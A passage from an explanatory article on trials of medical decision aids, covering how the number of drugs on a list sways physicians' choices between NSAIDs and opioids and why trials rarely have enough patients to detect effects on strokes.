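| Both cases | 44.0% | 62.1% |

Some increase would occur even if physicians picked at random, since they would choose an alternative half the time with one on the list and two thirds of the time with two. That could explain the hip results but not the back results, where 55 percent chose an NSAID when the list had two of them, 59 percent when it had three and 55 percent when it had four. Random picking would give 67, 75 and 80 percent. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have grouped the drugs into NSAIDs and everything else, and taken the larger group as a hint about what to prescribe.

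The trial can't show that 62.1 percent is better than 44.0, because the researchers designed the cases so that either choice was reasonable and told the physicians there was no single right answer. Their conclusion that longer lists may improve care depends on other evidence that NSAIDs are safer and more effective than opioids for back pain. If that is true for a given patient, a list that moves the physician away from oxycodone helps. But if physicians respond to the number of drugs of each kind, a list with three opioids and one NSAID might move them toward opioids. The physicians were also choosing for imaginary patients. Altinger and colleagues call for trials in real clinics that track patients' outcomes.

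### Why so few trials count strokes

Thomson and colleagues included health outcomes among the secondary measures in DARTS II, but 109 patients are far too few to show a difference in strokes. Suppose a decision aid raised the share of patients taking warfarin from 50 to 60 percent, a larger change than the Dutch prompts produced. With the figures used above, strokes would fall from 3.3 to about 3.0 per 100 patients a year. Researchers would need about 41,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference within a year. A few hundred patients can be enough to detect a difference in decisional conflict, which is measured by questionnaire.

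Large trials become feasible if researchers can take patients' outcomes from ordinary medical records. *A new clinical decision support tool*, a 2018 protocol, describes a plan for such a trial in 287 primary care centers in Catalonia. Some centers would get a tool, built into patients' records, to help doctors manage anticoagulants. The researchers would then compare complications and deaths between centers with the tool and those without it.

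Counting strokes and deaths would still not fully test decision analysis, because a patient may reasonably accept a higher risk of stroke to avoid bleeding. A fair test would measure how much each patient cares about each outcome and weight the outcomes accordingly. It would also need a group that gets the same information without the calculation, to show whether the calculation itself helps. DiAMOND came close to this comparison, but only the women in the information group saw the probabilities.
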